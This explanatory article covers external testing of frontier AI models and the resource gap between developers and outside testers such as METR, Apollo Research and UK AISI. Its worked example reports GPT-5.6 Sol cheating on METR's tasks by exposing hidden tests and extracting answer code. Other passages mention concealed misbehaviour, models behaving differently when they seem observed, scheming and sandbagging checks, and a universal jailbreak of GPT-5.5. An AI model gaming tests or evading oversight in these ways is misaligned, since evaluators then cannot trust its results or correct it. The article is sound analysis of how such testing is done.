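# Mandatory independent testing of frontier AI and the resources of outside testers

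## What external testing of frontier AI is and who does it

External testing of frontier AI is the examination of the most capable AI models, and of their developers' safety practices, by people the developers do not employ. Developers first allowed it voluntarily. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar arrangements. In nearly every case, the developer still decides whether outsiders test a model before release. The outsiders work with a small fraction of the developer's money, staff and computing power. Most disputes about external testing stem from either the developer's control over testing or this gap in resources.

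### Terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. There is no natural cutoff, so anyone who uses the term has to choose one. US laws and bills usually set it at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an audit profession, instead counts any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. It argues that capability tracks risk more closely than computing power does.

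An *evaluation* measures what a model can do or tends to do, and produces a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports an evaluation made up of 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, and the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5 per cent. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, for instance by writing prompts that get past its refusals. It produces a list of weaknesses, and a method that works is called a jailbreak.

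An *audit* checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and ends in a signed conclusion. A *compliance audit* checks whether the developer followed the law or its own published policy, not whether the result is safe, so a developer with an undemanding policy can pass.

That policy is usually a *safety framework*, the document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a High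 rating in July 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a model the Critical rating for the first time.

People in the field also classify tests by who carries them out, using terms from industrial inspection. In first-party testing, a developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, the tester has a stake in the developer, as a customer or investor does. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks testing GPT-5, but miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* points out that Microsoft is not independent because it is OpenAI's largest investor. Third-party testers have no such stake, though payment from the developer makes the distinction somewhat less clear. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never on condition of a particular result, and some decline the payment.

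### The testers

The best-known outside tester is probably METR, a non-profit that measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, especially in software and AI research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations, from GPT-4 and an early Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access and usage credits from the companies. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means a model pursuing its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and why. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, works on how AI companies should be audited.

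Other testers specialise in particular hazards. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests whether models can help with biological weapons. Irregular, a security firm, measures how well models can attack computer systems. Gray Swan, another security firm, tries to hijack models with hostile instructions hidden in the material they process.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release, by agreement with the developers. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that both had tested GPT-5.5.

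University labs supply many of the field's methods and benchmarks, but they mostly study models that are already public. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments likewise still rely on public information and products. Accounting firms have experience with audits in the strict sense, which give a signed opinion on whether something meets a standard, and compliance audits are their most likely way into the field.

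### One test from start to finish

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of voluntary testing before release, because METR and the developer both published enough for readers to follow the test from start to finish.

METR (2026) worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Their confidentiality terms cover the outputs of any unreleased model and whatever the tester discovers by using it, and the tester must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

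OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. METR could use the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safety restraints. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning written out before an answer. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about its own risks.

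The length of the test period varies a lot from model to model. According to miclchen's list, METR had three weeks with GPT-5, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and a human spot-checked it.

METR ran Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating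 as success gave an estimate that exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based its answer to this most important question on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared.

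OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before it was published. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it didn't change any conclusions or soften any wording because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight or accountability".

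The post appeared on 26 June. R&D World reported that OpenAI gave a group of "trusted partners" access to Sol the same day, so the public could not read the findings before the first customers could use the model.

The last step is the *system card*, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In its card of 9 July, OpenAI links to METR's report and summarizes it in one paragraph. The summary is fair on the main point, that the cheating had spoiled the measurement, but it omits all three estimates and the warning about oversight. OpenAI also adds that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence, an explanation that is not in METR's post. METR had written of "overt undesirable propensities, including cheating and concealing misbehavior".

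Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports what the other outside testers found. UK AISI had Sol attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it completed in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Irregular had Sol look for unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and it solved 19 of 197 challenges. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Readers who want to know what outsiders found usually start with a card like this one, which the developer writes.

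### Why outside testing is wanted

The usual argument for outside testing starts from a conflict of interest. A developer gains by releasing a model early, and its own staff judge whether the model is ready. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or to sign off in time for a launch. They also argue that close-knit teams stop voicing doubts and that outsiders bring new ones. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, so their enthusiasm for it should be treated with some caution.

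Outside testers do find vulnerabilities, however. In April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single method for getting past its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own red-teaming campaigns confirmed this, but UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the problem is fixed.

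An outside reviewer can also find fault with a developer's argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material from Anthropic, and did not think the company's report adequately supported its conclusion.

Public trust is another reason for outside testing. Customers, insurers and governments have to rely on safety claims they cannot check. Publishing more would only partly help them, because some of the evidence is secret for good reason, such as details of how a model might help someone make a weapon. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by reading a company's private books and publishing an opinion on them, and Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI.

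Testing alone does not make a model safe, because somebody has to act on the results. A test may also be a poor measurement. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Developers' own tests have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed, after which the company suspended access.

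Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only who seemed to be asking. The models were more cautious with apparent employees of AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. A future model that showed much less misbehaviour might worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR adds that a test before release cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour.

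CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A signed report can help a company in court or in a sales meeting even when the examination behind it was superficial.

### Consent and resources

Anyone may test a model that is already public. METR has examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Outside testers need a company's permission to test a model before release or to see the company's internal evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of this work.

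A pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows how much depends on that permission. The companies had no right to approve the joint report, which METR rightly counts as progress. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each could leave without any announcement until it had approved its own non-public information for inclusion. A company that disliked the direction of the inquiry could have dropped out without readers ever knowing that it took part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but even that is an offer from a developer. Illinois, by contrast, now has a law that imposes audit duties on large developers.

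Making independent testing mandatory would not give outside testers the resources to do it. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the main safety question was how dangerous a malicious user could make it by further training. OpenAI tested this by training the model to be as dangerous as possible and measuring the result. It asked outside assessors only to review its methods and results, because running such experiments takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have.

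## How large the resource gap is and what it does to the tests

Money is the easiest part of the gap to measure. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). It therefore spent about $20.9 billion, or roughly $9.5 million an hour over the quarter's 2,208 hours. This leaves out pay in shares, which was another $2.6 billion according to a Chinese financial site's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it would bring the rate to about $10.6 million an hour.

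METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from UK AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff, but gives no budget. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* offers researchers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000. If all 25 technical staff earn salaries in that range, METR spends roughly $6.25 million to $11.25 million a year on them. OpenAI spends that much in 40 to 71 minutes. METR also pays for managers, benefits and contractors, but even if these doubled the higher figure, the total would be less than OpenAI spends in two and a half hours.

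The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because most of its spending has nothing to do with safety. The company reportedly spent $34 billion in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to 13 bln but losses continue to mount* breaks down most of that total: $19.18 billion for research and development, $7.5 billion for serving customers, and $5.73 billion for sales and marketing. An outside tester doesn't need to run or advertise a public chatbot. Research and development alone came to about $2.2 million an hour, and most of that presumably went toward making models more capable. These figures don't separate out what OpenAI spends on looking for dangers, which would be the better number to compare.

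The table gives both rates, so that a tester of any size can find its place on the scale.

| Yearly sum | Hours of OpenAI's total spending, third quarter of 2026 | Hours of OpenAI's research and development spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $6.25 million (METR's technical salaries, low estimate) | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| $11.25 million (the same, high estimate) | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| $50 million | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| $100 million | 10.6 | 45.7 |

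On either measure, a tester with $100 million a year would have less than two days' worth of OpenAI's money.

Anthropic's spending is harder to estimate. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). That figure includes sales through cloud partners, which OpenAI counts only in part. In May 2026, a briefing published alongside The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* said that Anthropic expected an operating profit in the second quarter on revenue of $10.9 billion. If that forecast was correct, Anthropic spent less than $5 million an hour that quarter. Alphabet does not separately report what Google DeepMind spends on frontier models.

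### Computing power and staff

RTTNews reports that more than $10 billion of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025 were for services from Microsoft. Microsoft mainly supplies OpenAI with computing power. METR does not buy computing power on anything like this scale. Instead, developers give it free tokens, the units of text they use to measure and charge for the use of a model. METR's budget therefore understates the resources its tests use, and the companies being tested supply one of the main resources the tests need.

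A shortage of computing power can change what a test measures, because a model can do more when it gets more attempts and more time to reason. A tester with a modest allowance may learn what a customer can get out of a model but not what its developer can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. That figure is loose, and it compares companies with the public rather than with testers who receive free tokens.

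The size of a tester's staff limits how many questions it can take on at once. METR's November 2026 report on the capabilities of public models has 11 named contributors. Eight of them are among the 25 technical staff on METR's website, so one report occupied nearly a third of that group, at least part of the time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because a role without one "can't be audited". Few testers could meet that standard when auditing a company with thousands of employees. METR was hiring heavily in early 2026, but it has to compete with developers for the same people.

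### What an evaluation costs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff measure a model's time horizon. They first connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. For an unreleased model, they also have to set up access controls and deal with the quirks of a new API. They adjust the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on every task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs.

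The test runs should take about a day, but some have to start again because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Software and people then search the results for cheating, and several reviewers check every suspicious run. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out will look weaker than it is. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

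Testers must first build the tasks and measure how long they take a human. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. To estimate this, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the time horizon, including some that the model usually fails. Once a model passes nearly every task, its time horizon is beyond the longest tasks, and METR can only extrapolate.

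Each generation of models is more expensive to test than the one before. The cost of comparing a model with humans is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the hours per attempt, times the hourly pay. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours. This takes 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily costs more than $1 million, not including the cost of building the tasks. The essay contrasts this with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that cost about $100,000, a sum that shocked many academics in 2024.

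*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, finds that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the tasks in the LessWrong example had to lengthen at that rate, the same 100 attempts would take 32,000 hours a year later, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. At the same pay, they would cost $10 million, close to the high estimate for a year of METR's technical salaries. No tester will pay that for one set of tasks, so METR and others will have to use fewer human attempts or find another measure.

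METR's test suites show how quickly a test becomes too easy for new models. The tasks behind its first time-horizon figures, in March 2025, mostly took people eight hours or less. METR released a larger suite in January 2026 but warned in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had relatively few tasks to challenge the newest models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, called the larger suite nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The figures of 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in June, are far above that limit.

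The other way to raise the difficulty is to set tasks without a checkable answer, such as choosing a research direction. People then have to judge the results, and for many such tasks only the tester's own staff are qualified to do so. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 come close, and METR rates them "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. On this evidence, AI can't yet take over the design of the tests, which limits how far a small tester can use cheap AI labour to catch up with a large developer.

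Developers can find realistic tasks more easily than outside testers can, because their employees produce them every day. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real assignments from its staff than on METR's original suite. An outside tester would have to invent such assignments or pay someone for them.

Experiments on how much AI speeds people up have also become harder. METR used to let developers use AI on some of their tasks and not on others, but by early 2026 it considered this method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do without AI where they expected it to help. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer meant much. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a piloted replacement in which everyone gets the same task, making a training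 script run faster, and is randomly assigned one of two AI models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight. Each participant had eight hours of working time, so every additional data point takes a full day of a skilled person's labour.

### How long testers get before a release

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a short testing period rules out some tests. In 2025, METR had three weeks with GPT-5, enough for one full measurement and some further work. SecureBio had eight days in 2026 and UK AISI had three working days, neither of which would reliably have been enough for even one such measurement. Those two organizations run different tests, some of which are quicker, and three cases are too few to show a trend. But models now take on much longer tasks than GPT-5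 did, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and testing periods in these cases have not grown to match.

More time would also let testers look at evidence beyond scores. For GPT-5, METR used an AI reviewer to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that extending this approach to more capable models will take considerable work. METR staff also spent a few months investigating how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and published the results in November 2026. That investigation was not tied to a model release, and probably could not have been.

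Test results also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing a model's safeguards and the software around it after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want reviews after every major change as well as continuous automated checks, which would make testing a permanent expense instead of an occasional one.

### What the shortage does to the findings

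Some models go unmeasured because outside testers have limited resources. In mid-2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no time horizon. It says its capacity is limited and it cannot promise full coverage. UK AISI, in turn, was unable to verify GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards. Two of the best-equipped outside testers therefore had gaps in their findings on a leading, widely used model, METR on its capability and UK AISI on its safeguards.

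Outside testers sometimes test a different version of a model from the one people use. METR's chart lists "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which suggests that METR tested an early version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final version.

More often, the tester does produce a number, but it is uncertain. UK AISI's result for Sol, 7 successes in 10 attempts at a simulated network attack, is compatible with a true success rate of about 35 to 93 per cent. GPT-5.5's 2 in 10 is compatible with about 3 to 56 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the results suggest that Sol is the better attacker, but the evidence is not strong. Forty attempts each would probably settle the question, but would cost four times as much.

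Saving on human comparisons also makes the results less certain. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even when only a few people tried it. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The confidence intervals became 14 per cent wider, and counting the attempts in which people failed raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

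METR's measurements are therefore a better guide to the speed of progress than to the level any one model has reached. This limits their use in regulation, because a decision about whether to release a model depends on its level. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. When people are no longer ahead, their times are a less useful measure of how good a model is.

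People outside the field give METR's results a good deal of weight. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because METR's chart seems to show that AI will be able to replace workers. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could take over.

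### What a small team can find cheaply

Outside testers can find serious faults without a developer's budget. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, Sol's cheating and the gap in Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk were all serious, and each cost far less to find than OpenAI spends in an hour.

Some faults can be proved with a single example. One working jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail, no matter how many other attacks they stop. Similarly, anyone can check a flaw in a written argument. Finding such faults takes skill more than money, and a few good people with the right access may well do better than a large department that has grown used to its own product.

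Showing that a model is not dangerous costs much more than showing that it is. To conclude that a model cannot carry out some kind of attack, a tester has to set it tasks that are too hard for it and give it enough tokens and a good scaffold, because otherwise its failure may only reflect the test. These hard tasks are the long ones whose cost is rising quickly. For a model with downloadable weights, the tester would also have to train it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

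Testing for rare behaviour is also expensive because it takes many runs. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, a tester who makes 1,000 runs, about as many as METR uses to measure a time horizon, has roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing it even once. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester needs nearly 30,000 runs and has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. A developer with many users will have that many runs very quickly.

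Outside testers can answer some questions that would be too expensive to study themselves if the developer shares measurements it has already made. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far. Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs, the computing power it used in each area, its unreleased models' scores and its own estimates of how much AI was speeding up the work, and let METR interview staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for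 the year.

A small team produced one of the year's most important findings about a frontier developer, but it relied on Anthropic's measurements, which no outside tester could have produced on any budget in the table. METR also says that much of the non-public evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides remain quite uncertain how to combine it.

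## Why outside testers stay short of money and staff, and ways to fund them

METR's study of how fast research is moving at Anthropic was free to read, so legislators, insurers and rival developers could all use it. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report lists benefits of independent evaluations for AI companies, governments and the public. Economists use the term "public good" for something that people can benefit from without paying. Everyone who benefits wants the work done but would prefer somebody else to pay, so together they offer less than it is worth to them.

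Some buyers have their own reasons to want an audit. Miles Brundage gave several examples to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*: large businesses may demand an audit before they buy a model, insurers before they write a policy, and investors before they put in billions. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has already given money to AVERI, Brundage's institute. But each buyer wants an answer to its own question. An insurer that covers interruptions to a client's business needs to know how often a model fails. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because other people would bear most of the loss.

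Developers buy tests too. Apollo Research (2026) reported that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and expected to have trouble meeting it as a non-profit. A developer gains a lot from learning about a fault before its customers do, but much less from having the fault published, which is what the public needs. So the market for testing can grow while testing for publication remains underfunded.

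### Whose money testers accept

Developers could easily pay for all the testing anyone has proposed, but a tester that depends on their fees may hesitate to upset them. The best-known testing organisations have quite different policies on taking developers' money.

METR refuses money from frontier developers and donations that their employees make or direct. Its rule used to be less strict. In an earlier fundraising appeal, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR's donors now include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and The Audacious Project, which is housed at the conference organisation TED.

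AVERI accepts model usage credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Unlike METR, it accepts gifts from developers' current and former employees if they are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried". AVERI does not conduct audits itself, so a donor's employer is never its client.

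Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as they do in older industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no grants or investment from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it.

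In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors and set up a product team, whose first tools monitor AI coding agents. Apollo said it would give priority to companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents. It tests some of these companies' models. Its published rules cover grants and investments but not product sales. Two board seats are reserved for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first, but only one of these seats exists so far.

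METR gives up the largest source of money in the field, which makes its independence easy for readers to check. Apollo's income can grow with demand, but readers have to trust its internal rules.

### Competition for staff

Barnes's account of what limits METR's growth has changed. In her fundraising appeal, she wrote that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies meant METR's recruiting depended partly on fundraising. By August 2026, she had told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find the people, according to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR then had 35 staff, and Barnes wanted a team many times larger. It was offering up to $503,000 a year.

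METR's success with donors is weak evidence of how well other testers can raise money, because METR is unusually famous. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff and two years of work. That goal comes to about $464,000 per employee per year for all expenses, including rent, which is less than METR's highest salary.

The skills are scarce partly because people acquire them at the developers. Barnes explains that METR has to judge safety arguments that depend on fine details of how a company trained its model, so it needs people who might otherwise work for such a company. Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI. But former employees may have a conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees often hold shares they cannot sell for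 some time. Under Apollo's rules, such a person could not help evaluate their old employer, which may be the developer they understand best.

People also move to the developers. Kahn reports that auditing takes a rare mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies to be audited often lure away the people who have it. According to the contributor note in Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's frontier AI law, six of the report's 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs by the time it came out. Two went to developers, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a writer, joining Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, joining OpenAI. Two other writers joined Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, one joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research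 body.

The sample is small and consists mostly of policy specialists, and the note gives no reasons for their moves. But it does show that developers, governments and funders all recruit from the group that designs oversight of developers.

Universities could in principle train more testers. But Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that developers are drawing away both professors and students, and with them the expertise to govern what the developers build. Professors who leave also stop training students, so their departure may reduce the supply of testers for years.

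### Free credits

METR does not take money from the companies, but it does accept free access to their models, which Barnes herself listed among METR's conflicting incentives. She added that several companies provide this access for research even when METR is not testing one of their models.

If a company withdrew the free tokens a tester had planned its research around, the tester would have to find a lot of money or drop projects. The tester would know this even if the company made no threat. Barnes describes this incentive but not a case in which a company used it. AVERI refuses cash but accepts credits, so it has the same weakness, although it presumably needs fewer credits because it runs no audits.

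Donors could solve part of the problem by giving testers enough money to buy tokens at the public price, but this would not give them access to unreleased models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Kahn, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access. A developer with this duty would find it harder to withdraw testers' credits.

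### Public money and donations

The standard remedy for an underfunded public good is a public budget. The most generous recent US proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the private verifiers it licensed. It could pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows, which may matter as much as the funding, given METR's experience.

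Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. The only audit mandate so far is at state level, where budgets are smaller. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that most people working on private verification in the United States think government is too bureaucratic to evaluate such fast-moving technology and expect politics to interfere with staffing and funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. Political pressure might therefore keep a government tester from publishing unwelcome results, even if it is independent of the developers.

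Philanthropy already pays for much of the work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for research on evaluations and expected typical grants to be $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Some later grants are far larger, such as the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, announced more than $30 million from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

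Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient in July 2025. If Barnes is right that METR can raise what it needs, "insufficient" now seems too strong for the best-known groups. But the support still seems unpredictable. Coefficient Giving funds both AVERI and Epoch AI, so it could hurt several organisations at once if it changed its priorities. It is also hard to sustain a permanent audit team on a two-year grant.

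The AI Safety Fund combines company money with donations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund's main purpose as supporting new model evaluations and red-teaming techniques. The Forum is an industry body that leading developers set up, but it chose an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to administer the fund, with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. This puts some distance between a company and the researcher who receives its money. However, the fund was designed to support research on testing methods, which is different from paying someone to examine a contributor's latest model.

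Koivula and Tlaie would extend the idea to the examinations. Companies would pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. An assessor that worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period. No company could then punish an assessor by taking its business elsewhere, though companies could still leave the fund in retaliation unless a law required them to pay.

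### What a levy would raise

A compulsory levy would remove that option. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI spends about that much in five hours, but it would be a very large sum for the testers.

| Existing or proposed funding | Amount | What $50 million would be in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| METR's technical salaries, estimate for one year | $6.25–11.25 million | 4.4 to 8 times as much |
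| AVERI's goal, averaged over two years | $6.5 million a year | 7.7 times as much |
| Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | 2.2 times as much |
| FAR.AI's support from several funders | over $30 million | up to 1.7 times as much |
| Proposed authorisation for CAISI | $100 million a year | half as much |

At METR's highest advertised salary, $50 million would pay about 99 researchers for a year, before other costs. That is nearly three times METR's staff. A levy on a single company would be enough to expand the field significantly, if testing organizations could find the people to hire.

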